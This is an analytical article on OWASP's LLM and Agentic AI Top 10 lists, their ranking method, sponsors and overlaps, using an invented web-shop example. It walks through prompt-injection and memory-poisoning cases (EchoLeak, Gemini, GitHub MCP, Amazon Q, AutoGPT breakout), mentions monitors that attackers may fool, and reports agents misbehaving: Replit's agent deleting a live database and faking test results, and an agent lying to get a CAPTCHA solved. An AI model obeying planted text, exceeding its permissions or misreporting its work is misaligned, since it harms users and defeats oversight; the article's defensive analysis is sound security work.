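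The remaining changes were smaller. The new name Data and Model Poisoning covers tampering with a finished model as well as its training data. The entry probably also absorbed Backdoor Attacks, an October candidate about hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. Tripwire notes that the supply chain entry now included models that run on users' devices and newer methods of adapting a model, which can rely on outside components. Excessive Agency rose two places and grew longer because more companies were building agents. The project revised the list again in 2026 and kept all ten categories, according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*.

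### Who writes the AI lists, and who pays?

Version 1.1 credits nearly 500 experts, of whom just over 125 contributed actively. By November 2024, the project counted more than 500 experts and 5,500 community members. OWASP (2026) announced that the project had passed 30,000 members, but these are LinkedIn members, who can follow the group with one click. The number of people who write and edit the lists is certainly much smaller.

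Most contributors to version 1.1 worked for companies. Many came from security firms, and others from Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Google and the model developer Cohere. Only a few gave a university as their employer. The group was more varied than the vendors that supply the web list's data, and it included people who build models and run cloud services.

The OWASP Foundation supports the project, but the project said this help was limited, so in November 2024 it began to seek its own sponsors. It announced the first eleven together with the new list:

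- HiddenLayer, Lakera, Lasso Security, Pangea Security, PromptArmor and Prompt Security
- Mend.io, Palo Alto Networks, Securiti, Snyk and Synack

Sponsors choose between gold, silver and corporate levels. In return, the project offered them a stronger reputation as "a thought leader in the industry" and insight into industry trends. F5 and WitnessAI joined as gold sponsors in 2026, with Evoke Security and Mondoo at the silver level.

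These companies have a commercial interest in the list, because developers who read about the risks may want to buy protection against them. Trend Micro's *What are the OWASP Top 10 risks for LLMs?* explains the list to potential customers and mentions the company's gold sponsorship. The project also publishes a guide to security products, which became an online directory. Wilson said there were almost no commercial tools for language model security in spring 2023, and described a "healthy and growing landscape" a year and a half later. The list and the market have probably helped each other grow.

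Sponsors can also take part in the work. Itamar Golan was on the core team for the 2025 edition while running Prompt Security, one of the first sponsors. PromptArmor said it contributed its own AI threat intelligence. There is no evidence that either company secured an entry, and a company doesn't have to be a sponsor to benefit. Walsh called the revised list "incredibly validating" for IronCore and recommended embedding encryption, which IronCore sells. Still, Wilson's point about how many companies use RAG is a good reason for the entry on embeddings.

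The project guards against vendor influence mainly by working openly. It published the candidates and the raw results of the first vote, and invited anyone to comment on the drafts. Scott Clinton, its co-lead, promised that sponsorship would help it provide "open and neutral" resources. OWASP's general rule of vendor neutrality also applies. These measures let outsiders see what the group did but don't stop a vendor's employees from proposing an entry and voting for it. The sponsorship announcement includes no requirement to declare an interest or abstain.

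## What happened when the 2026 language model list was checked against recorded incidents?

For the 2026 LLM Top 10, OWASP combined a vote among practitioners with a count of recorded incidents. Steve Wilson told ReversingLabs that this was the first time in three years that the project had enough data to use in the decision. Prompt injection, the most famous risk on the list, won the vote but wouldn't have made the top ten on incidents alone.

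### How OWASP combined votes and incidents

The project collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI. It then built classifiers, programs that assign each record to a category. They sorted 6,639 records, and the other 1,075, about 14%, had too little detail to sort. In the ranking, the vote counted for three quarters of the weight and the incidents for one quarter. The web Top 10 relies more on data than on its survey, which decides at most two places.

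According to ReversingLabs, the project's leaders didn't want one odd year of incidents to overrule the judgement of hundreds of practitioners. They thought a quarter was enough to move an entry by "a tier" where practitioners' beliefs differed greatly from the evidence, but not enough to rewrite the list.

ReversingLabs also reports that this balance determined every final rank, which would mean that no editor moved an entry by hand. The claim is hard to check because the three most detailed accounts of the document don't give the vote totals, the number of incidents in each category, the accuracy of the classifiers or the formula. Those accounts are from ReversingLabs, Invicti (*OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, 2026) and Respan, a company that sells attack tests for AI agents.

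An invented example shows how much a quarter weight can change. Suppose each category gets a score from 0 to 100 for votes and another for incidents, and OWASP combines them like this:

`0.75 × vote score + 0.25 × incident score`

| Category | Votes | Incidents | Combined score | Score with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Injection | 100 | 5 | 76.25 | 52.5 |
| Sensitive Information Disclosure | 70 | 80 | 72.5 | 75 |
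| Excessive Agency | 60 | 65 | 61.25 | 62.5 |
| Improper Output Handling | 50 | 20 | 42.5 | 35 |
| Misinformation | 30 | 90 | 45 | 60 |

Under these weights, a category that trails another in the vote can overtake it only if its lead on incidents is more than three times its deficit in the vote. Misinformation is 20 points behind Improper Output Handling in the vote but 70 points ahead on incidents, so it ranks higher. The lead on incidents can't exceed 100 points, so a category that trails by 34 points in the vote can't overtake the other. With equal weights, Prompt Injection would fall from first to fourth.

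The ranking also depends on whether OWASP combined scores or places. If it had averaged places, Prompt Injection, first in the vote and eleventh at best on incidents, would have got at best 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5. A category that came second on both would have got 2 and finished ahead. Invicti describes Sensitive Information Disclosure, second on the published list, as the one entry where vote and incidents fully agree, so averaging places would probably have put it first.

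The weights can still produce the published order if OWASP combined scores and Prompt Injection won the vote by a wide margin, as in the table. Otherwise, someone must have adjusted the result. Invicti's account is consistent with an adjustment, since it says Prompt Injection kept first place mainly because of OWASP's explanation for the low incident count.

The incident ranking must also have had more than ten categories, because Prompt Injection fell outside the top ten. The published list has only ten entries, and Prompt Injection is one of them, so at least one category with more incidents has no entry of its own. Perhaps OWASP counted some narrower risks separately and merged them afterwards. Respan reports that the project added several newer risks to existing entries because small new categories would have fragmented the list for no gain. For example, attacks that hide instructions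 in images or audio went into Prompt Injection. If OWASP counted those attacks separately, its figure for Prompt Injection undercounts the incidents that the published entry covers.

### The new order

All ten categories survived from 2025, but only two kept their places.

| 2026 | Entry | 2025 | Move | Change in scope or emphasis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt Injection | 1 | None | Images, audio, lasting memory and agents |
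| 2 | Sensitive Information Disclosure | 2 | None | Leaks through logs, tool calls and even response times |
| 3 | Excessive Agency | 6 | Up 3 | Little new text |
| 4 | Supply Chain | 3 | Down 1 | Model files that aren't what they claim to be |
| 5 | Data and Model Poisoning | 4 | Down 1 | Later training that strips out a model's safe behaviour |
| 6 | Unbounded Consumption | 10 | Up 4 | Attacks that are cheap to make and expensive to suffer |
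| 7 | Misinformation | 9 | Up 2 | Wrong answers that other software acts on |
| 8 | Hidden Context Exposure | 7, as System Prompt Leakage | Down 1 | Everything hidden that the model reads |
| 9 | Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | 8 | Down 1 | None |
| 10 | Improper Output Handling | 5 | Down 5 | Programmers' terminals, automatic downloads and AI-written code |

Unbounded Consumption climbed further than Excessive Agency by Invicti's own figures, although Invicti calls Excessive Agency's rise the biggest on the list. Improper Output Handling moved the furthest of any entry. OWASP numbers its entries by rank, so "LLM06" means Excessive Agency in the 2025 list and Unbounded Consumption in the 2026 list. A test report that cites the number without the year is ambiguous.

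Excessive Agency rose because companies gave their models more to do. Jeremy London of Keeper Security told ReversingLabs that most applications were simple chat interfaces when the list began, but that agents with memory and access to files had become normal by 2026. *なぜ今、OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026を読むべきか 第2回* (2026), a column from the Japanese IT company NTTデータ先端技術, reports that the entry gained little new text. It concludes that a risk people had already described was now showing up in practice.

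In OWASP's press release, Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity calls Excessive Agency the risk on which expert judgement and the incidents agree most clearly. This agreement is somewhat weaker evidence than it sounds, because voters may have read about the same incidents OWASP counted.

The three accounts explain the danger of Unbounded Consumption better than its rank, since none gives its place in the vote or on incidents. Eilon Cohen of Pillar Security told ReversingLabs that one request to an agent can set off dozens or hundreds of operations, as the agent reasons, calls other services and retries steps that fail. If our shop asks its agent to trace a missing parcel and the courier's system is down, the agent might keep trying all night at the shop's expense, even with no attacker involved. Limiting how many questions customers can ask wouldn't help. Cohen recommends budgets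 for each user, caps on an agent's steps and automatic cut-offs.

A change in an entry's rank between editions doesn't measure the effect of the incident data, since voters may also have changed their minds. To isolate that effect, OWASP would have to publish the ranking based on votes alone.

### Two entries that grew as they fell

**Hidden Context Exposure** replaces System Prompt Leakage. It extends the entry from the developer's instructions to anything the application gives the model but doesn't show the user, including policy documents the application has looked up and descriptions of the tools the model can call.

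Suppose a customer gets the shop's agent to describe its refund tool and learns that it accepts any account number and that refunds under $200 need no approval. The customer hasn't stolen anything yet but now knows what to ask for. Invicti reports that OWASP treats exposure mainly as something that makes other attacks more powerful. The severity can range from trivial to critical, depending on what the leaked material makes possible. OWASP advises developers to assume that users can discover all hidden context, so that context shouldn't contain passwords or rules that only work while they stay secret.

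**Improper Output Handling** used to be mostly about web pages and back-end systems that trusted a model's reply. Invicti describes two additions:

- Programmers often read a model's output in a terminal, a text window that treats certain character sequences as commands. A reply containing such sequences could erase a warning from the screen.
- Many chat windows load pictures automatically. If an attacker gets the model to include a picture whose web address contains Anna's order details, her browser sends those details to the attacker's server when it requests the picture.

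Respan adds that the entry also covers insecure code that AI assistants write in large amounts.

Advait Patel, who created OWASP's DockSec tool, told ReversingLabs that output handling fell because everything above it had become more urgent, not because it had become safe. He is right that a rank doesn't measure absolute danger, but a wider entry should attract more votes and incidents, so a fall of five places is surprising. Developers may be less worried about a problem they know how to fix, since they can check and encode a model's output much as they already do with text from users.

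### Why are there so few recorded prompt injections?

OWASP calls its explanation a "defense effect". Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes the document: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". If a thousand people try to talk the shop's agent into a refund and the refund system turns them all down, the shop is under constant attack and pays to resist it, but has no incident to report.

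This is probably part of the answer, but the argument would justify ranking prompt injection first whatever the databases contained, because a large number of incidents would be taken as a sign of danger and a small number as a sign that teams were working hard to prevent it. Heavy defence also doesn't always keep a risk out of the databases. Developers can reliably prevent SQL injection, yet it still had 397 CVE entries in the NIST researchers' 2019 data.

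The explanation also seems to conflict with what people at OWASP say about the defences. Wilson told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their techniques faster than models are learning to detect them. In June, OWASP's Ariel Fogel called prompt injection an "unresolved problem", according to *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026). The explanation and these statements could both be true if attackers often fool the models but the surrounding software prevents damage that anyone would report.

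The count may also be low because vulnerability databases mostly record flaws in products, not attacks on the companies that use them. If a planted review tricks the shop's own agent into paying out $40, there is no product flaw to record, and the owner has little reason to tell anyone. Jericho (2015), in *SQLi Disclosures and the Last Five Years (Transparent Statistics)*, criticised statistics that used CVE data without context and pointed out that CVE has never promised to include every publicly disclosed flaw.

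Another possible reason is that incidents are classified by their consequences rather than their causes. The column from NTTデータ先端技術 quotes an example from the Prompt Injection entry itself. An attacker plants text in a support ticket or a feedback form, and a user's model reads it and uses that user's access rights to copy out a database. The attack starts with prompt injection, is made possible by excessive permissions, and results in a leak, so a classifier that has to choose one category could reasonably choose any of the three.

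A diagram in the OWASP document helps show this problem by arranging the ten entries in rings, with ways into a system on the outside, amplifiers in the middle ring and three final impacts at the centre. The amplifiers are Excessive Agency, Hidden Context Exposure, Vector and Embedding Weaknesses and Improper Output Handling. The impacts are presumably Sensitive Information Disclosure, Unbounded Consumption and Misinformation. People who report an incident usually know what went wrong in the end but may never learn how it started. Their reports would therefore tend to raise the count for impacts and lower it for prompt injection, even if nobody had defended against prompt injection.

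The classifiers could also have made mistakes. A short report may be enough to recognise a leaked address, but recognising prompt injection requires some account of the text that misled the model. The 1,075 unsorted records may therefore include unusually many prompt injections. The sorted incidents average about 664 per category across ten categories, so the unsorted group is large enough to affect the ranking.

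Each explanation predicts something different, and the right data could separate them.

| Possible reason for the low count | Data needed | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Defences stop most attacks | Logs from similar applications with strong and weak defences | Attempts are common everywhere, but successes are concentrated where defences are weak |
| Databases miss attacks on companies | Confidential incident reports from a broad sample of companies | Prompt injection makes up a much larger share than in the public records |
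| Incidents are under their consequences | Separate labels for the cause and the result of each incident | Prompt injection caused many incidents that OWASP counted elsewhere |
| Classifiers miss injections | A random sample that people have sorted by hand, including unsorted records | The classifiers overlook injections more often than other incidents |

OWASP could test the labels and the classifiers on records it already holds. It could assign several categories to one incident, as *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents* (2026), an open dataset that appeared in June, does. That dataset contained 7,725 incidents, close to OWASP's 7,714, but no account of OWASP's method lists it as a source.

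Until someone makes such comparisons, a company can learn very little about its own risk from the low count. Prompt injection deserves a high rank because researchers have repeatedly shown that it works and developers can't reliably prevent it, and neither fact depends on the incident databases.

### Why did Misinformation come so high on incidents?

Misinformation had the widest gap on the list between its rank in the vote and its rank by recorded incidents. Voters put it near the bottom, but it came near the top on incidents. Respan says the evidence raised it several places, though it finished only two places higher than in 2025.

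OWASP attributes this to voters underestimating the harm a false answer can now cause. When the shop had only a chatbot, an invented ten-year guarantee misled one customer. An agent might enter the guarantee in the order system, and other software might then approve free repairs for years. In Invicti's example, a coding assistant reports a serious flaw that doesn't exist, and an engineer spends three hours looking for it.

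The choice of databases may explain as much of the gap. A chatbot's false statement isn't normally entered in the CVE register as a vulnerability, but it is the kind of incident that AI-harm databases record. The person it misleads can also notice the mistake and complain, whereas the victim of a prompt injection may notice nothing.

A single source could account for nearly all of the Misinformation incidents, as an invented breakdown of the 6,639 sorted records shows. Suppose 5,000 came from vulnerability databases and 1,639 from the AI-harm database. If Misinformation accounted for 1% of the vulnerability records and half of the harm records, it would have about 870 incidents, well above the average for ten categories. Without the harm database, it would have 50 and would probably be close to last. Invicti doesn't mention the harm database and describes the incidents as coming from public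 vulnerability databases, so its readers could easily miss how much the result might depend on one source.

The category's name may have added to the count. OWASP uses it for false or misleading output credible enough to influence a person or a program. A classifier might also include political propaganda deliberately made with AI, which is a misuse of AI rather than a flaw in an application. The project had left such uses out of the 2025 list, but they can easily get into a collection of incidents. The open dataset, for example, includes deepfakes and other AI-enabled harms alongside prompt injections. Its software package, *genai incidents*, draws on several collections of AI harms as well as the CVE register.

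OWASP could publish the ranking separately for each source to show how much of the result came from the harm database. If Misinformation is near the top only in that database, the gap is due more to what different databases collect than to voters' blind spots. OWASP could also count how often software acted on the false answer and how often a person believed it. Its warning about agents would be much stronger if software acted on the answer in many cases.

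Even if most of the incidents came from one database, voters may still have ranked the risk too low. Security specialists spend their time thinking about attackers, but a model can invent a guarantee without one. The lack of an attacker makes little difference to a shop that has to honour the guarantee. Patel similarly says that the vote measures what practitioners worry about and the incidents measure what has caused harm.

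### Assume the model will be fooled

The document's main advice is to "Stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled" and to design the rest of the system so that nothing important breaks when the model is fooled. The shop's refund program, for example, could refund only an order that belongs to the logged-in customer, only up to the price paid and only to the original card. A planted review might still trick the agent into requesting a $500 refund to a stranger, but the program would block it.

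Dave Hayes of FusionAuth, which sells login and access software, told ReversingLabs that he finds this approach sound because a developer can write permissions that work the same way every time, while no one can guarantee how a model will respond to misleading text. He would spend less on protecting the model's input and more on limiting what the agent can reach, with access that expires quickly and that the company can revoke.

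OWASP wrote in October 2023 that no prevention within the model was foolproof. The 2026 edition mainly gives that point more prominence and applies it to all ten entries. This is a smaller change than Hayes suggests, because he thinks the previous edition still offered some hope that a model would resist being fooled.

The project's leaders say they can now support their containment advice with evidence. But the incident count only shows where damage occurred. To show that applications with tighter permissions suffer less damage, OWASP would need to compare similar applications with different limits. The better argument for containment is still technical, because developers have no reliable way to separate instructions from data inside a model.

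Containment also helps less against Misinformation than against most other entries, because a chatbot needs no special permission to promise a guarantee that doesn't exist. For this entry, OWASP recommends basing answers on authoritative, current sources and checking claims before acting on them, according to Infosecurity Magazine. If false answers are as common as the incident count suggests, a company that only restricts its agents will miss one of its most frequent problems.

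Larry Maccherone, the founder of Lumenize, told ReversingLabs that he agrees with the advice in principle but expects the industry to respond with more gates, approval steps and policy checks. Reviewers can inspect ordinary software before release because its code stays the same, but an agent works out its behaviour each time it runs, so nobody can approve that behaviour in advance. He would rather have systems that notice failures quickly, trace the cause and adapt to prevent a repeat. He is also sceptical of Excessive Agency's high rank, because an agent with too little freedom can't find and repair its own security gaps. He says "The cure for excessive agency is more agency", provided it has the right target.

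His criticism is strongest against approval steps. An employee who has to approve two hundred refunds a day will soon stop reading them, so the step will add a delay without much safety. But a fixed limit doesn't require anyone to predict the agent's behaviour. The refund program can reject a payment to a stranger's card whether the agent requests it because of a planted review, a misunderstanding or a trick nobody has thought of.

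Learning from failures also requires a first failure. The shop can accept one wrong refund as a lesson, but not the deletion of its customer database. And if the agent can rewrite its own safeguards, an attacker who fools it may be able to rewrite them too. Maccherone's feedback would be most useful inside limits that the agent can't change, where it could show the owner which limits are too loose and which stop the agent from doing its job.

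## Why did AI agents get a list of their own?

Until 2025, OWASP gave its main advice on agents in one entry of the LLM Top 10, Excessive Agency, where it tells developers to limit what a model can do. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario write in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, the post that launched the new list, that the people working on agents "felt that we have to go deeper".

Our web shop example shows why one entry might not be enough. Limiting refunds is good advice for an agent that issues them, but it doesn't help the owner find a false refund policy in the agent's memory or tell whether a message that appears to come from the courier's agent is genuine.

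### From one entry to seventeen threats

The company Precize drafted a Top 10 for agentic AI before OWASP did, and the draft is still available on the software index Ecosyste.ms. Its roadmap scheduled version 1.0 for January 2025, and it already had entries on manipulated goals and memory and on the "blast radius" of a failure.

In February 2025 OWASP published its own catalogue of threats to agents. It contained 15, from memory poisoning (T1) to the manipulation of users (T15), as the summary in *Agent Security* shows. The revised version, OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), appeared in December with 17 and credits Precize among its sources. OWASP groups the threats under six questions:

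- Does the agent decide for itself which steps to take?
- Does it rely on stored memory?
- Does it act through tools?
- Does it depend on logins or other proofs of identity?
- Does it need people to approve or use its work?
- Does it work with other agents?

The Agentic Top 10 followed in the same month. OWASP (2025) dates the document 9 December, a day before the press release. More than 100 people contributed, and a review board with members from NIST, the Alan Turing Institute, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Cisco, among others, checked the result. In the slide deck *Agentic Security*, Sotiropoulos (2026) adds that OWASP consulted companies and public bodies such as Airbus, JPMorgan and Britain's financial regulator.

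### How seventeen became ten

The launch post doesn't explain how the group chose the ten entries, but the descriptions show roughly which threats each entry covers. Tool misuse and memory poisoning became entries almost unchanged. Identity & Privilege Abuse appears to combine two threats, the theft of an agent's identity and the abuse of its permissions. Human-Agent Trust Exploitation covers the manipulation of users and probably also attempts to wear out human reviewers with too many requests.

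Two threats have no entry of their own. One is resource overload, which the LLM Top 10 largely covers under Unbounded Consumption. The other is untraceability, meaning that nobody can reconstruct what an agent did or why. The agent list covers it mainly through advice to keep good logs, which is surprising because the web Top 10 has had a category for logging since 2017.

OWASP also updated the catalogue in December to match the agent Top 10, and supply chain attacks became threat T17. The catalogue still contains a passage saying that agents don't need a separate supply chain threat because the LLM Top 10 covers it.

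Neither the launch post nor Sotiropoulos's slides include votes or scores to show that the numbers ASI01 to ASI10 are a ranking. The order seems to follow the parts of a system, from an agent's goal and tools to its memory, then to groups of agents and the people who use them.

Sotiropoulos also gives a better guide to priorities than the list's numbering. He describes eight kinds of deployment, from an assistant built into office software to a network of agents from different companies, and names the entries to focus on for each. Agent Goal Hijack, number one on the list, is a focus for five of the eight deployments. Identity & Privilege Abuse (number three) and Human-Agent Trust Exploitation (number nine) are each a focus for six.

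### The ten entries

The shop examples are invented. The last column gives the incident that the launch post attaches to each entry.

| Entry | How it works | What it could look like in the shop | Incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | Planted text replaces the agent's task with the attacker's | The owner asks for a summary of reviews, and a planted review makes the agent issue a refund instead | EchoLeak |
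| ASI02 Tool Misuse & Exploitation | The agent uses a permitted tool in a harmful way | A misleading request to clear out old orders makes the agent delete current ones | Amazon Q |
| ASI03 Identity & Privilege Abuse | An agent ends up with access meant for someone else | The agent that counts stock receives the refund agent's password, and an attacker makes use of it | None |
| ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | The agent loads an outside tool, prompt or agent that an attacker has tampered with | A parcel-tracking tool returns hidden instructions | GitHub MCP exploit |
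| ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | The agent writes or runs harmful code | While preparing a sales report, the agent runs a script from a stranger's web page | AutoGPT |
| ASI06 Memory & Context Poisoning | False information stays in the material that the agent consults later | A customer plants a lifetime refund policy, and the agent applies it for months | Gemini memory attack |
| ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Agents accept messages without checking who sent them or whether they make sense | A fake courier agent reports fifty parcels lost | None |
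| ASI08 Cascading Failures | One error spreads from agent to agent | A wrong stock count makes one agent cancel orders and another refund them | None |
| ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | A person approves something harmful because the agent seems reliable | The agent reports that it has verified a supplier's new bank account, and the owner pays a thief | None |
| ASI10 Rogue Agents | The agent departs from its purpose and keeps acting | The agent refunds everyone because refunds improve the shop's ratings | Replit |

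Some of the names were still changing around the launch. OWASP's press release calls the first entry "Agent Behavior Hijacking".

Sotiropoulos and colleagues write that these "are not theoretical risks". Their six incidents only partly support this, because several were demonstrations by security researchers. Positive Security showed that text on a web page could make AutoGPT, an early open-source agent, run an attacker's commands and break out of the container meant to isolate it. In the Gemini case, planted text entered the long-term memory of Google's assistant and could affect its answers weeks later. The GitHub case involved the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect agents to tools. Text planted on GitHub reached a programmer's agent through MCP, and the agent could then use its access to leak private code.

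In a real attack on Amazon Q, a coding assistant, someone added a prompt to its code repository that instructed the agent to wipe the user's system. Amazon unknowingly shipped the prompt to users. Cycode's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* puts the number of installations at more than 950,000, but according to OWASP, the prompt failed to run as intended.

The clearest case of damage was at Replit, where a coding agent deleted a live database, but no attacker was involved. So when the list launched, there was good evidence that attacks on agents could work, but much less that criminals were profiting from them.

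Sotiropoulos's slides give scenarios for the four entries without an incident. In one, a security agent mistakes harmless traffic for an attack, and other agents respond by shutting down parts of the network. Researchers had studied some of these risks, though. In April 2025 the security company Trustwave showed that a fake agent could advertise itself in a directory, win tasks from other agents and intercept sensitive data. OWASP has linked that demonstration to ASI03, ASI07 and ASI08.

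OWASP doesn't always classify the same incident consistently. In the launch post, Amazon Q illustrates Tool Misuse and Replit illustrates Rogue Agents, but the catalogue from the same month lists both under supply chain attacks. Either label is reasonable for Amazon Q, since the prompt arrived through the supply chain and would have done its damage through the agent's tools. The supply chain label is harder to defend for Replit, because the cause given in the catalogue is poor separation between test and live systems. OWASP has also filed a flaw in OpenAI's Operator agent under seven of the ten entries, so anyone counting incidents per entry will need firm rules for classifying them.

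### Rogue agents

The last entry needs the most care because it covers both a model's own misbehaviour and attacks from outside. Resilient Cyber's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, by a member of the review board, quotes a definition that begins with "malicious or compromised AI agents", which suggests an attacker. But the launch post describes agents that showed "misalignment, concealment, and self-directed action", and gives Replit as its example.

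The catalogue separates the two more clearly. Threat T13 covers malicious or compromised agents, while T7, Misaligned & Deceptive Behaviors, covers harmful strategies that an agent develops "without direct malicious input". The separation is still incomplete, because a longer description of T7 starts with attackers who exploit prompt injection.

The cause matters when fixing the problem. Suppose the shop's agent refunds three hundred customers overnight. A planted review may have tricked it, or a tampered update to one of its tools may have changed its instructions. Or the owner may have told it to raise customer ratings, and the agent found that refunds raise them. Screening reviews might prevent the trick, and checking updates might prevent the tampering, but neither would help if the owner's instruction caused the refunds. A nightly cap on refunds would limit the damage in all three cases,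 which is the best argument for one shared entry.

The Replit incident is also weak evidence that agents deliberately deceive people. According to the catalogue, the agent produced false test results to hide its failure, and Sotiropoulos repeats in his slides the claim that it "hid it and lied about it". The results may well have been false, but a language model can invent a test result for the same reason it invents a guarantee. Sotiropoulos himself seems wary of calling the deception deliberate. He puts "deceptive" in quotation marks, says this is "not a Terminator Movie", and cites OpenAI research on how an emphasis on supplying answers makes models invent more.

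Some of the catalogue's other examples are stronger. In one, an agent claimed to have a vision impairment to get a hired worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep programs out. But the catalogue should not include the example of a military drone that reportedly turned lethal in a simulation after its operator called off the mission. The US Air Force officer who told that story in 2023 later said it was a thought experiment.

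OWASP had considered the subject of this entry before. Its LLM Top 10 group dropped alignment from its first draft in 2023 and passed over a similar proposal in 2024. Misalignment is easier to describe as a security risk when the model can take actions such as deleting a database.

### EchoLeak in both lists

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot, an assistant that can read a user's email and files. An attacker could send the user an email with hidden instructions. When Copilot read that email during an ordinary task, it could leak confidential material to the attacker without the user clicking on anything.

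OWASP files EchoLeak under ASI01, ASI02 and ASI06. The entries from the LLM Top 10 in this table are the closest matches by definition.

| Stage | LLM Top 10 | Agentic Top 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot treats text in the email as an instruction | Prompt Injection | Agent Goal Hijack |
| The planted text sits among the material that Copilot relies on | Prompt Injection | Memory & Context Poisoning |
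| Copilot uses its access to gather email and files for the attacker | Excessive Agency | Tool Misuse & Exploitation |
| Confidential data leaves the company | Sensitive Information Disclosure | Tool Misuse & Exploitation |

Improper Output Handling could also apply if the data leaves in a web address that the user's program loads automatically. Identity & Privilege Abuse fits less well, because Copilot used permissions the victim already had, so nobody needed to steal a password.

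The agent list is useful here because a conventional permission check would not catch this problem. The user may read these files, and Copilot acts for the user. But the task changed from writing the summary the user wanted to sending files to a stranger. Under Agent Goal Hijack, OWASP recommends checking that any high-impact action matches the user's intent before the agent takes it.

The check is hard to build. OWASP suggests that a second model could watch the agent and flag large departures from its goal, but an attacker may be able to fool that model too. A fixed rule that stops Copilot from sending data to unknown addresses would be more dependable, and a developer could already have derived it from the Excessive Agency entry. EchoLeak is therefore better evidence that agents need more detailed guidance than that they have an entirely new kind of flaw.

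OWASP now uses the LLM and agent lists together. OWASP (2025) matched each incident in its round-up for the second quarter of 2025 to the LLM Top 10. In its round-up for the third quarter of 2026, it matched incidents to both lists.

### A component or an actor?

In August 2026, OWASP tried to settle which list covers what. According to Invicti, the LLM Top 10 covers a model used as a component of an application, while the Agentic Top 10 covers a model that acts by using tools, keeping memory between sessions, and affecting other systems. A10 Networks, a security vendor, bases the distinction on authority, since a model on its own only makes suggestions but an agent has credentials that an attacker can inherit.

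The line works well for simple cases. The shop's first chatbot only answered questions, so its owner could ignore ASI07, which covers communication between agents. If the courier also starts using an agent and the two agents exchange messages, the LLM Top 10 offers little guidance on checking whether those messages are genuine.

The division between model and agent risks works less well for the LLM Top 10. Excessive Agency, which rose to third place in 2026, applies only to models that can act. Prompt Injection now also covers agents and lasting memory. OWASP added cross-references to the agent list under Excessive Agency and Unbounded Consumption, which help readers but also show that both entries include agent risks.

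| Subject | LLM Top 10 (2026) | Agentic Top 10 | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted instructions | Prompt Injection | Agent Goal Hijack | The method of attack, or its effect on the agent's task |
| Poisoning | Data and Model Poisoning; Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | Memory & Context Poisoning | Training data and stored documents, or what the agent saves as it works |
| Supply chain | Supply Chain | Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | Parts that developers choose before release, or parts that the agent loads while running |
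| Too much power | Excessive Agency | Tool Misuse; Identity & Privilege Abuse | How much power the developer gave, or how the agent uses it and passes it on |

Prompt injection and goal hijack overlap but are not the same. An attacker can use prompt injection to make a chatbot swear without giving it a new goal, and can redirect an agent by forging messages from other agents. Lakera, which sells AI security, argues that the technique is the same but matters more in an agent, because its effects continue beyond one reply.

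The lists differ more substantially on poisoning. Sotiropoulos notes that companies increasingly adapt an agent by adding to its memory instead of retraining the model. Developers can control and test a training run, but memory changes while customers are using the system. Even here, the lists overlap. The catalogue leaves weaknesses in document lookup (RAG) to the LLM Top 10, but the slides include poisoned document stores under ASI06.

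The case for separate entries is weakest for supply chain risks. An agent may pick up a new tool mid-task, so nobody can approve every part in advance. But the basic advice in both lists is to know where each part came from, pin its version and isolate it. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that the 2026 guidance stresses how much AI risks now overlap.

Sources disagree on how much of the agent list is new. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Agent Threat Landscape* calls 11 of the original 15 threats entirely new, but says this is its own judgement. OWASP's catalogue ties ten of the 17 threats to particular entries in the LLM Top 10. For example, Tech Jacks counts rogue agents as new, whereas OWASP describes them as a way to exploit Excessive Agency.

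The threats without such a tie mostly concern identity, people and interactions between agents. They are the strongest argument for a second list, but they had the least evidence at launch. At least five of the six entries with a named incident extend a risk already in the LLM Top 10, while the two that require several agents, ASI07 and ASI08, had no named incident. This may simply reflect how new the technology was. In the press release, Tal Skverer of Astrix Security said that agents in production were "still in their early stages".

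### More lists, and a score

OWASP had not published a revised Agentic Top 10 by autumn 2026, and the round-up for July to September still used the first edition. OWASP has instead added other documents to accompany the list.

The OWASP MCP Top 10 covers the protocol that connects agents to tools, and Cycode advises companies that use MCP to read it alongside the agent list. Another Top 10 covers non-human identities, the accounts and keys that programs use. The project has also published a guide to building secure MCP servers and a list of data security risks for generative AI. In September 2026, OWASP announced an Agent Control Standard.

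The AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) is meant to rate how serious a flaw is. According to the reference page *OWASP*, version 0.8 appeared in March 2026 and extends CVSS. A version number below 1.0 suggests the scheme was unfinished. It is needed because the harm from a planted review depends on what the agent reading it can do.

One reason for separate lists is space, since OWASP could have fitted the agent risks into the LLM Top 10 only by dropping or greatly broadening existing entries. A separate document also lets specialists in identity or agent protocols update their part without waiting for everyone else. Steve Wilson said agents bring "a different class of threats" and promised that OWASP would keep updating the LLM Top 10. The Infosecurity Magazine opinion piece *Turning the OWASP Agentic Top 10 into Operational AI Security* similarly argues that the risks of agents are distinct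 enough to need new ways of thinking about governance.

But more lists also mean more work for readers and more ways to misread them. An organization with one agent now has twenty AI risks to consider, several of which appear on both AI lists, in addition to the ten web categories. The lists also change at different times. The agent list still cites the LLM Top 10 by its 2025 numbers, most of which refer to different entries in the 2026 edition. OWASP has tried to manage this with an appendix to the 2026 LLM list that maps its ten risks to nine other frameworks, three of them OWASP's own, with the version of each framework noted.

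Vendors also have reasons to welcome each new list. In OWASP's press release, the security company HUMAN said it had been preparing for these threats and recommended its own product for governing agents. The threats are real, but a buyer could easily buy a separate product for each list when one well-placed limit would cover entries in both.

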